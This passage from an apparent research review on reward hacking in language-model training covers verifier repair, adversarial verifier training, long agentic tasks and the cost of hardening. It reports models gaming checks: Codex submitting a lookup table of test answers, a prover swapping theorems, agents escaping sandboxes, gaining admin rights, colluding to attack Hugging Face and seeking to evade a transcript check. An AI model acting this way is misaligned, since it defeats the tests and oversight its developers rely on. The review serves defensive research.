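The repair model could write suitable tests in both repair runs, but without the fifth detector it almost never received a case to work on, so detection was the limiting factor. Exploitation fell tenfold with no gain in Pass@8, so closing these gaps didn't make the policy better at coding within 60 updates. The remaining exploitation rate of 2.1 percent is still far above the rate in the main experiment. This kind of repair is also hard to apply to tasks without a reference solution, because the expected outputs come from it.

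### What small Python tasks leave open

In these experiments, the repair model was eight times the size of the policy. A laboratory training its most capable model has no stronger model to make the repairs. The hacker-fixer experiments suggest that a weaker model can stop many exploits, but they tested models that had finished training, not a policy that was still learning.

The detectors also suited the flaws unusually well. They check for edited tests, leaked files and redefined equality, which are exactly the weaknesses of the eight families. They caught all 731 exploits of the two new types, but those exploits also involved reading an answer from a variable or a file. An unfamiliar kind of exploit may leave none of the evidence such detectors look for, as happened on a small scale in the bitwise task.

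Replaying an exploit is easy when the whole attempt is one piece of Python code, but an agent that works for hours in a live container may depend on a background process, an outside server or the exact timing of a command. If the replay fails because one of these has changed, the second gate could accept a patch that doesn't fix the exploit. Lu and colleagues expect that such agents will also require monitoring of the container's files and system calls.

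Patches would probably transfer less effectively between tasks too. Each family had 32 tasks with the same layout, so one good patch could secure all of them. Terminal tasks vary more, which limited the benefit of shared patches in Zhong's experiments. With fewer transfers, more flaws would stay open until the policy exploited them.

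## Training the policy and the verifier against each other

When no program can check an answer, builders use a model as the verifier. It may be a reward model trained to score answers, a language model acting as judge, a grader that applies a written list of criteria (a rubric), or a model that writes tests. Builders can retrain such a verifier when it has a flaw, though they can't correct the flaw by rewriting a line of code. Some researchers retrain the verifier while the policy trains, so that the policy and the verifier learn from each other.

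### A judge that accepted nonsense

Gaia2 is a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a list of correct ones. Code checks exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model judges free text. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, report using an early version of this verifier as the reward in training. On search questions, the only action that counts is the final message to the user, so the reward depended heavily on the judge. The policy learned to fill that message with increasingly complex strings of code until the judge passed them. In one case, the agent had to name the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It promised an answer in its message, then wrote a long series of nested conditions that contained no name.

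The team added a second check of each message's style, whatever the task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments, but they give no exploit rates. The check probably works because no legitimate reply looks like a page of broken code. A policy that exploited the judge with ordinary prose might still pass it.

Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier on 450 attempts that people had labelled. When a language model alone judged the whole attempt, 53 percent of the attempts it accepted were correct, compared with 99 percent for the full verifier. Those attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, so they are weaker evidence about a policy that has had a whole training run to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

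### What each side earns

People repaired the Gaia2 verifier by hand. To automate such repairs, builders need to decide what the verifier should earn.

Let V(x, y) be the score between 0 and 1 that the verifier gives to answer y on task x. Training the policy maximises the expected score, E[V(x, y)]. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that with a fixed pass/fail verifier, this objective counts accepted mistakes the same as correct answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately weakened verifiers and scored every rollout with an exact one. One overly lenient verifier lowered the true reward in every replication, and a second did more harm.

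The verifier can't simply aim for the opposite of the policy's goal, because it would then reject everything. It also needs credit for accepting valid work. If g(x) is a valid solution and a(x) is a wrong answer chosen by an attacker, the contest can take this form:

max over V, min over a: E[V(x, g(x))] − E[V(x, a(x))].

The attacker tries to raise the second term, and the verifier tries to widen the gap. A verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0, and a perfect verifier scores 1. But computing the score requires knowing which answers are valid, and neither player can supply that information.

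Unlike a pure attacker, a real policy can also earn reward by solving the task. Its objective conflicts with the verifier's only over wrong answers and valid answers that the verifier rejects.

### When the best reply keeps changing

Suppose that a policy can't yet solve a task but knows two ways to fool a judge. It can invent a citation or hide an empty answer in jargon. The judge can look for only one of these at a time. The table gives the policy's reward:

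| | Judge checks citations | Judge checks for jargon |
|---|---|---|
| Policy invents a citation | 0 | 1 |
| Policy uses jargon | 1 | 0 |

If the policy invents citations, the judge's best reply is to check them. The policy then does better by using jargon, so the judge switches to checking for jargon, and the policy goes back to inventing citations. Each change looks like an improvement against the current opponent, but after four changes both sides are back where they started.

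The problem remains when both sides learn more slowly. Let p be the probability that the policy invents a citation and q the probability that the judge checks citations. An exploit succeeds with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. If the policy gradually adjusts p to raise this probability and the judge gradually adjusts q to lower it, the pair (p, q) circles the point (1/2, 1/2) without reaching it.

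When each side divides its choices evenly between its two options, neither can gain by changing, but half of all attacks still succeed. Players can approach this point by responding to the average of their opponent's past moves instead of the latest one. Because this is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the averages converge to the stable point even if the individual moves keep changing. If the judge can learn the second check without forgetting the first, neither exploit earns anything. Cycling therefore requires some limit on the judge, such as forgetting or being unable to run both checks without rejecting valid work.

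The game also changes when the policy can do the task honestly. Suppose it succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the judge makes each check half the time. Honest work then earns 0.6 on average and an exploit earns 0.5, so the policy should do the work. But the judge then stops receiving exploits, and if it trains only on the policy's current answers, nothing in its training preserves the old checks. If it drifted towards checking citations 70 percent of the time, jargon would earn 0.7 and exploitation would return. This is a reason to keep old exploits in the verifier's training data.

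### Provers and verifiers

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained language models in a contest of this kind. A large model, the *prover*, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller verifier estimated whether they were correct. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions by the original prover and by the provers from earlier rounds. It learned to score correct solutions higher.
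2. The prover trained against this verifier in two roles, which the prompt assigned at random. In the "helpful" role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that did so.

Both models restarted from their original weights in every round, and only the collection of solutions carried over. The reward that worked best uses V′, a solution's score minus the average for its batch. If V′ is positive, the prover earns V′ when the solution suits its role and −V′ when it doesn't. Any solution with a score at or below average earns −1, so the sneaky prover gains nothing from a wrong answer unless the verifier scores it above average.

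When the verifier's initial training had used a thousandth of the prover's computing power, the sneaky prover needed more steps each round to find wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones. The team also trained separate attackers on three different rewards. None of them broke a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 steps, except in the first round. Two of the three could still exploit the smaller verifier until the fifth and last round.

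The relative size of the models mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar verifier, but acknowledge that badly chosen settings could also explain the result. If they are right, a laboratory can't make its verifier safe just by using a copy of the policy.

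The closest result to cycling came with another reward, which gave the prover a constant penalty whenever a solution didn't suit its role. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell between the second and fourth rounds and rose again from the sixth, so the verifier didn't improve steadily. Kirchner and colleagues attribute this instead to the two roles quickly developing distinct styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning anything about correctness.

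Training for the verifier's approval also made the helpful prover less accurate than a prover trained only for correct answers, although people working under a time limit found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check. The method used the correct answer to every problem. It would be most valuable on problems whose answers nobody knows, but the team left those for future work.

### Reward models that keep learning

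Another approach, which takes less compute, is to attack a reward model before using it to train any policy. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to find answers that fool leading reward models, then added them to the models' training data, which made the models harder to exploit. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters tended to drift less from their starting point when trained with hardened reward models, and a language model preferred their answers. Medium and strong hardening gave no significant difference in preference. The language model judge might also share some of the reward models' weaknesses.

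Another option is to keep the reward model fixed and train a detector. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a "Hacker" policy to attack a frozen reward model and an "Auditor" to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. A Hacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although it earned nothing for flattery. Similarly, an Auditor trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others. This is encouraging for builders who can't practise against every exploit in advance.

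*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model throughout the policy's training. Its tasks are mathematics problems with known answers. Math-Verify, a rule-based program for checking answers, is strict about their form. In a test, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct answers. A reward model that sees the reference answer is more flexible but easier to fool.

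Cooper combines the two. The reward model scores the policy's answers, and the policy learns from the scores. The system then picks an answer that Math-Verify accepts, and an assistant model rewrites it to reach a wrong result. The reward model learns to score the original above the altered version. Hong and colleagues could not use the answers that Math-Verify rejects as wrong examples, because 28 percent of those in the test were correct and the reward model would have learned to reject valid work.

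Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, had these average scores on five mathematics tests:

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated with the policy | 42.7% |

A second model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, gave the same ordering. (Its published average with the fixed reward model is 38.9 percent, but the five scores average 29.2.) With the fixed reward model, Qwen's training reward jumped to almost 1 around step 120, while its accuracy on a separate test fell from 58 to below 52 percent. When the reward model was updated, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

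The updated reward model stayed about 89.7 percent accurate on a standard test of verifiers throughout training. The one that wasn't updated had scored 89.4 percent, and the policy still learned to exploit it. So accuracy on a standard test is a poor guide to whether a verifier will resist exploitation during training. It's also unclear exactly why the updates helped, since the wrong examples came from the assistant model and not from the policy's own exploits. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the collapse, which Math-Verify alone also avoided while scoring only half a point lower.

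### Test writers and coders

For programming tasks, the learned verifier can be a model that writes tests, but a poorly chosen reward quickly makes it useless. If the model is rewarded when its tests accept correct programs, it can maximize its reward by writing tests that accept every program. Rewarding it for making programs fail instead favors tests that reject every program.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, propose a reward that avoids both. Their method, CURE, has one model write several programs and several tests for each task, and runs every program on every test. A set of trusted tests decides which programs are correct. Suppose w of the programs are wrong and a new test accepts a of these. The test earns w − a if it accepts every correct program, and −a if it rejects even one. With 6 correct and 10 wrong programs,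 the rewards look like this:

| What the test does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 |
| Accepts the 6 correct programs and rejects 8 wrong ones | 8 |
| Accepts only the 10 wrong programs | −10 |

The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models wrote correct programs 5.3 percent more often after training, and 9.0 percent more often when their own tests were used to pick the best of several programs.

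CURE also comes with a theorem about when generated tests can be trusted, which shows what happens if both sides share a blind spot. Let u be the share of generated tests that are correct, α the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and β the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. Assume that correct programs pass all correct tests and fail all wrong ones. As the number of tests grows, a correct program is certain to pass more of them than a wrong one only if

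u(1 − α) > (1 − u)β.

With u = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.04, so correct programs win. But if the coder and the tester misread the task in the same way, wrong programs will usually pass wrong tests. If β rises to 0.9, the right side becomes 0.36 and wrong programs win. Writing more tests then makes this mistake more likely. The theorem treats programs and tests as independent samples, which is doubtful when one model writes both.

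This wasn't a risk in CURE's main training, because the coder earned reward only for passing the trusted tests. It matters more when the reward comes from generated tests. Wang and colleagues also tried that and report gains competitive with those from trusted tests.

*Code-A1* (2026) trains one model to write code and another to test it, with opposing rewards for passing tests and exposing defects. A single model that does both jobs and can see its code while testing it can write trivial tests to earn easy rewards. Hiding the code prevents this but produces generic tests that miss specific bugs. Code-A1 therefore uses separate models and lets the tester read the code. Part of the tester's reward is for valid tests, so it can't succeed just by writing tests that no code could pass. The coder matched or outperformed models trained on human-written tests. Separate rewards remove the incentive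 to collude, but two models with similar training may still misunderstand a task in the same way.

### A problem writer against a fixed proof checker

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GAR*, keep the verifier fixed and train the tasks instead. One model combines two existing mathematics problems into a harder one, another program translates it into Lean, and a prover makes 16 attempts at a proof. Lean checks every attempt. If a share p of the proofs pass and the prover alters the theorem in a share m of them, the problem writer earns

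(1 − p)(1 − m), or 0 if no proof passes.

The writer therefore gets the most reward for problems that the prover can only just solve, which kept the problems getting harder. The original prover's success rate on new problems fell from 29.2 percent in the first iteration to 7.7 percent in the fifth, while the trained prover's stayed above 20 percent.

The gain on standard tests was smaller. GAR raised the stronger of the two provers from 77.9 to 80.3 percent on a set of 244 theorems, a gain of six theorems. Ordinary training on a fixed set of problems lowered that prover's original score by one theorem. GAR took about 140 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors for each prover.

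Lean doesn't accept false proofs, but the prover learned to replace the theorem with an easier one and prove that instead. Without a penalty for this, the share of problems on which it did so at least once in 16 attempts rose from 42.9 to 74.1 percent over five steps, while with the penalty the share stayed below 40 percent.

That penalty is mild: a proof of an altered theorem still earns half the normal reward, because the team feared that a ban would stop the prover from correcting its own mistakes. If the prover can always prove an altered theorem, altering gives a higher expected reward whenever its chance of proving the original theorem is below one half. GAR trains the prover only on problems with a pass rate of one half or less, so this applies to practically all of them. The problem writer may also have an incentive to write impossible problems. If altered proofs count towards p,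 an impossible problem that the prover "solves" once in 16 attempts by altering it earns the writer about 0.88, close to the maximum. Checking each finished proof against the original theorem would remove the exploit.

### Rubrics that change during training

A policy can also overfit to the judge that applies a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with two judges and compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of reference models. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel 76 to 82 percent of the time. The scores it gave rose sharply during training, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel 92 percent of the time, the policy kept improving until the end of training. The panel still disagreed, though, about some of the criteria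 that this judge newly marked as satisfied.

Such a gap between judges is a useful warning sign. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures it every 20 steps, using a stronger judge from another model family. Its remedy, according to *RubricArmor* (2026), is to leave out randomly chosen criteria at each step. This resembles the mixed strategy in the citation game, since the policy can't predict which checks it will face. But if all criteria have equal weight and the same number drop out each time, an answer's average score is the same as under the full rubric. Any benefit must then come from the variation between steps, and the method can't fix a bias that affects every criterion.

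Other methods rewrite the rubric as exploits appear. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes a criterion with a loophole from a rubric that is missing a criterion, and argues that new exploits require updating the rubric during training. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, replaces static rubrics with ones that evolve as the policy explores. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the rubric updates in *DR Tulu* include negative rules against exploits that have appeared in training.

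Repeated patches can make a rubric too strict. In *AMARIS* (2026), a model that detects an exploit must reword the criterion and add a penalty. It then searches a memory of earlier failures, and if the exploit has occurred before, the new penalty must be stronger than the last. This should help prevent cycling, but a valid answer that resembles an old exploit could face growing penalties. AMARIS tells the model to weigh stability against adaptation, which at least slows this growth. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that an overly strict verifier can discourage exploration, so the policy may stop trying unusual but valid solutions.

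### Fixed checks and past opponents

Nearly all the successful designs with learned judges or tests kept some outside source of truth, such as known answers or trusted tests. *Sci-CoE* (2026) relies on such a source less than most. A single model first learns to solve and verify science problems from some labelled examples, then trains on both tasks without correct answers. An additional reward favours what the paper calls geometric consensus. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that the solver and the verifier share. By the inequality above, the second stage can work only if wrong solutions seldom pass wrong checks, which is hard to know without correct answers.

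A fixed check reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. About 4 percent of the answers that Math-Verify accepted in Hong's test were wrong, and Cooper would teach its reward model to prefer answers like them. In GAR, the proof checker worked correctly, but the prover changed the question. A fixed check protects training only if it covers the whole task and the policy can't exploit it directly.

The evidence for training on past opponents is mixed. Kirchner and colleagues adjusted the proportions of old and new solutions until one verifier became more robust from round to round, which suggests that the mixture matters. But when they used the same proportions with the constant-penalty reward, robustness didn't rise steadily. So training on old exploits wasn't enough when the prover's reward led it to produce uninformative ones.

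A verifier can also become robust only to the kind of prover it trained against. In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues gave the prover no roles and rewarded it only for convincing the verifier. Over the rounds, the prover generally took longer to fool verifiers that had trained on its earlier solutions. But when they attacked those verifiers with sneaky provers trained on the other two rewards, the verifiers had become more robust in some cases but not in others.

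## How task openness and episode length widen the exploitable surface

In most of the training experiments described so far, the policy wrote a single answer or a short program. Developers also train models to work for long periods with many tools, which leaves more room for exploits. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still slip through, especially as its training tasks become more complex and its models more capable.

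Three features of a task give a model more room for exploits. More tools let it take more actions at each step. A longer episode, or rollout, has more steps at which a shortcut can enter. When the result is large, such as a whole operating system, the final check covers less of it. A task can have some of these features without the others. A formal proof can take thousands of steps, but a proof checker examines every one. Changing a setting on a website may take only a few clicks, but the browser and the machine it runs on allow many other actions.

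### How shortcuts add up

Suppose that a task consists of 50 subtasks, and that each has a 2 percent chance of containing a shortcut that nothing guards against. If these chances are independent, the probability that the task contains at least one is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64.

The chance that a shortcut exists would be about 10 percent with five subtasks and about 87 percent with 100. Whether the policy finds it depends on the odds of discovery and the number of attempts.

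Real subtasks are not independent, partly because they share code. If all 50 use the same test runner, and the runner is the only thing that can go wrong, the chance of a shortcut is still 2 percent, but that shortcut would work on every subtask. The average number of exploitable subtasks is one with or without sharing, so sharing makes shortcuts rarer but much more damaging.

Subtasks also depend on one another's results. A model that fakes a database in one subtask may fail the next, which has to query it. Such failures expose some shortcuts without any extra check. The dependence can also lead to further cheating, because the model may have to fake query results that match the fake database.

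Longer tasks also give builders more places to check. If a check after each subtask catches a share c of the shortcuts there, the probability that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − 0.02(1 − c))^50.

Checks that catch 80 percent of shortcuts reduce the risk from 64 to 18 percent. They would have to catch 98 percent of shortcuts to lower the risk for the whole task to 2 percent, the same as for a single subtask.

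### Many tools and a limited evaluation budget

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a theory of why extra tools make evaluation harder. An evaluator has to consider whether the model used each tool correctly, and also whether it combined them correctly, for example by passing the right output from one to another. If a share α of all pairs of tools interact, the number of aspects to evaluate with T tools is at least

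N = T + α T(T − 1)/2.

With α = 0.2, this gives 19 aspects for 10 tools and 1,090 for 100 tools. A developer who can run two checks per tool could cover every aspect of the 10-tool system, but only 18 percent of the 100-tool system. As tools are added, the share covered tends towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

Wang and Huang also conclude that hacking gets worse without limit, but their model doesn't establish this. In the model, the agent divides its effort according to a mixture of the evaluator's priorities and the designer's. With no evaluation, only the designer's priorities would remain, and the agent would divide its effort exactly as the designer wants. So lower coverage doesn't always mean more distortion.

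They also consider the objection that one judge could assess the whole result at once, and reply that a single score leaves most aspects of quality uncontrolled. But a single score can depend on every part of the work. Lean's kernel, for example, returns one verdict on a proof, and that verdict depends on every step. A single judge is a weak check only if it overlooks much of the work, which is likely when the work is long and varied.

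The theory predicts that the same model, given more tools, will do worse on qualities that nobody evaluates. Wang and Huang propose an experiment to test this but don't run one.

### Visible and hidden tests of large programs

There is better evidence on large results. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programming projects to build from a written specification. The smallest was a parser for JSON, a common data format, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version. The largest was an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group some records, while a hidden test did both in one query. The measure is the gap

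Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of project size, but the largest gap was 21 percentage points for projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. (The paper's abstract gives 28 points and omits that the figure describes the worst runs.) Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, though (R² = 0.21).

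Stronger models had smaller gaps on average. If this pattern holds, the gap in training will depend on whether developers lengthen tasks faster than models get better at completing them honestly.

An exploit can displace real work, as happened in one run where OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler. Codex produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it ran the visible test programs through the compiler already installed on the machine, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure around Codex kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it chose the lookup program over the compiler.

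Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping records couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, although they don't consider it deliberate. A verifier that ran only the visible tests would give both programs a high score, so training on those scores would reinforce incomplete work as well as cheating.

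However, a gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise without any attempt to exploit the visible tests. The team also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and that nobody had tuned to SpecBench's tests. It passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. This 14.5-point gap arose mostly because the compiler accepted invalid programs. The tests used during its development contained only valid ones.

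Longer optimisation can widen the gap between test scores and performance in real use, even on small programs. In an earlier experiment, reported in an appendix to the paper, agents tried to speed up 43 programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured each program's speed on its own, and the hidden score measured the speed of a full training job that used it. The share of cases in which only the visible score improved rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. In some of these cases, the program may have become faster but taken up too little of the job to noticeably affect its speed. Each step was an attempt by an already trained model, not a training update.

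### Chains of up to seven steps

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* varies length more directly, linking its tasks into chains of up to seven steps in which each step uses files from the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more common up to four. The average rate jumped to 8.1 percent at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly. Chains of simpler tasks followed a similar pattern at lower rates, with 2.3 percent at five steps.

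A constant risk per step would produce a different curve. A risk of about 1.7 percent per step gives 8.1 percent over five steps, but it would give 11 percent over seven. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being graded on data the models can't see, whereas they can check their own work in the first four, for example by counting records. If so, much of the effect comes from uncertainty about the grade rather than from length. Testing chains of equal length with the hidden check in different places would help separate the two.

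The samples are also small. Each model ran five chains at each length, so 8.1 percent is about five chains out of 65, and the levelling off after five steps could easily be due to chance. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

### When the boundary fails

Every environment has a boundary that limits which files, networks and services the model can reach. This boundary can fail even if the verifier works perfectly.

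In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* described an accidental example. The company had placed models in a sandbox without web access and asked them to recover a code word from a software project. It had removed the project's later history and the file containing the word, so it expected every model to fail, but one run of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro submitted the right word. The model had reached the web through a connection the sandbox needed for its own operation and found the original project online. Prime Intellect has since added lists of allowed and forbidden sites that also apply to this connection, and developers of other evaluation software have made similar fixes.

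The verifier made no mistake in this case, because the submitted word was correct. Better tests could not have prevented the escape, just as cutting off the network would not have stopped Codex from building its table of answers. It is even debatable whether the model disobeyed, because it was told to use the environment's contents and capabilities, which turned out to include web access. A model following its instructions can easily cross a limit that the builder assumed but never stated or enforced.

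The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved several flaws at once. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the ExploitGym evaluation, in which an agent must use a known security flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were communicating through a shared service. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on finding solutions.

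One problem was that many of the agents had unintentionally impossible tasks, because the security flaw they were supposed to use could not get them into the program. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These 198 made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

The verifier was weak too. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking into anything. They held back because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject strings obtained in the wrong way, and hundreds of them looked for a way around this check. METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check, so the strings would have passed.

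Finally, the boundary let the agents reach each other and the internet. A secure boundary would have prevented the attack, but the verifier would still have passed the strings. A better verifier alone would have left the agents connected, with impossible tasks and a reason to look for help.

This was an evaluation, so no training update reinforced the behaviour. But OpenAI later reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible and found that it had already earned reward for crossing boundaries during training. In one task, the model had to publish a post with a particular last-updated time on a simulated social-media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the model gained administrator rights on the machine and changed it there. The verifier rewarded the result. Such probing became more common as a training run progressed. Redwood Research, which took part in METR's investigation,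 adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

The evaluation also fits the idea that longer episodes create more opportunities. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed the agents, the more likely they were to join the message board. Hard tasks probably account for part of this, because an agent that solves its task early has no reason to keep looking.

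### Remedies and their cost in realism

Checks on intermediate steps can catch a shortcut before later work builds on it. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, they cut exploits by about a third. The benchmark's task chains also recompute earlier results, so a forged file doesn't pass just because it has the right format.

But every check can reject valid work. If each of 50 checks wrongly rejects 1 percent of valid results, independently of the others, only 61 percent of fully valid runs will pass them all. Builders also have to decide the steps in advance, so a model that finds a better route may fail, even though people who do such work are usually free to choose their own. Rewarding the model for each step brings back the problem of the boat-racing agent, which collected points along the course and never finished. Giving only a final reward, and only if the run passes the checks, is safer.

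More thorough tests don't always help either. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so 9 points is about one test. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest these tests help when a model can do the work but has no reason to, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

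Narrower permissions reduce the number of available actions, but they can also remove tools an agent needs to do the task honestly. Codex's task was to write a compiler in C, and it needed the installed compiler to build its own code. Removing the installed compiler would have stopped Codex from using it to fill its table, but would also have stopped it from building that code. An environment builder could offer a service that compiles only the agent's project, though the agent would then be working in a less ordinary setting.

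OpenAI now bars its high-risk workloads from direct internet access and lets them use a cached service where a workflow needs it. This removes many ways to exploit the environment, but models trained this way get less practice with live websites. Restrictions can also backfire if builders don't adjust the tasks. OpenAI found that models probed their environments most when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. Before restricting access, a builder should check that each task can still be solved.

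Simulated services, such as a local copy of a website, let the model practise without affecting anyone outside. They work well if they include every function the task requires, which the simulated social-media site did not. The model may also notice differences from the real service and learn that its actions in the simulation have no consequences.

Anthropic has described four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models attacked real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had left them connected, and individual runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. One model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite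 strong evidence against this. Anthropic found no single cause in training, and this kind of reasoning did not become more common during its training runs, so nothing shows that practice in simulations produced it. Still, the incidents suggest that developers should not rely on a model to notice when it is acting on real systems.

Splitting a long task makes each part easier to check. If a task of 50 subtasks is split into ten parts of five, each part has about a 10 percent chance of containing a shortcut, compared with 64 percent for the whole task. There is still one shortcut on average among the 50 subtasks, but each shortcut can earn only the reward for its own part. Builders can also start each part from a verified state, so that a fake result in one doesn't carry over to the next.

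When builders split a long task into short ones, the model loses practice in planning a large project, noticing its own earlier mistakes and making the parts work together. The database that failed when a query combined two features would have passed if each feature had been a separate task. Builders can keep some long tasks to provide this practice and use short ones to teach individual skills. The long tasks will still need checks on the combined result, which are the hardest checks to write.

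## What an exploit-resistant verifier costs

Builders could keep attacking and repairing a verifier indefinitely, so they have to decide when another round is no longer worth the money. A cost curve helps them decide by plotting the share of attacks that still succeed against the amount spent, with the verifier's acceptance rate for valid solutions held constant.

### Fifteen rounds of hardening

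Zeng and colleagues published enough intermediate results to draw such a curve for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They saved the environments at several points in the hacker-fixer loop and had Claude Opus 5 attack each version three times per task. The table gives percentages of attempts:

| Rounds completed | Attacks with access to the verifier's code | Points gained per round | Blind attacks | Ordinary attempts that pass |
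|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separation only) | 96.1 | – | 30.1 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 76.8 | 9.7 | 18.3 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 1.3 | 13.1 | 91.8 |
| 10 | 67.0 | 1.2 | 12.7 | 91.5 |
| 15 | 63.1 | 0.8 | 12.1 | 91.2 |

The first two rounds achieved more than half of the reduction against attackers that could read the code. Against blind attackers, the first five rounds achieved 17 of the 18 points of reduction. A builder worried only about blind attacks could stop after about five rounds, because later rounds mainly protect against attackers that know or can guess how the tests work. The pass rate on ordinary attempts also fell by 3.2 points, so the condition about valid solutions holds only approximately.

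Five measurements are too few to show whether the attack success rate will keep falling or level off. From round 2 onwards, a straight line that falls by about one percentage point per round stays within 1.4 points of every measurement. If that trend continued, attacks would stop succeeding after about 75 rounds. A curve that levels off at around 55 percent fits about equally well, and most attacks would then still succeed however many rounds were added. The results for rounds 10 and 15 differ by 12 attacks out of 306, which is too few to favour either the line or the curve.

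Rounds are also an imperfect measure of spending. The loop usually stops early on tasks where attacks keep failing, so later rounds probably involve fewer tasks and cost less. The curve might look less flat if plotted against dollars. The curve applies to only one attacker, and a stronger model would probably succeed more often at every point.

### The bill for model calls

The full loop cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task in model calls, while collecting attacks and then making a single repair cost $0.24. With checks on the patch, the single repair lowered the success rate of attackers with the code from 96.1 to 83.3 percent, a reduction of about 53 percentage points per dollar. The full loop lowered the rate by another 20.2 points for an additional $1.21, or about 17 points per dollar.

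Leaving out the checks on patches didn't save money. The loop then cost $2.08 per task, perhaps because it accepted more patches and had to attack more new versions. Hiding the verifier's code from the attacker reduced the cost to $0.54, but attackers with the code still succeeded 91.2 percent of the time. The single repair was cheaper and more effective than hiding the code.

Hardening cost $1.65 per task on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench. All these figures are too low, because they omit task preparation, hardware (16 graphics processors for the KernelBench experiments), and some calls to the judging and reviewing models. Even so, they are of the same order as a figure in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. The survey cites an automated loop that repaired nine of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60, or 40 cents per successful repair.

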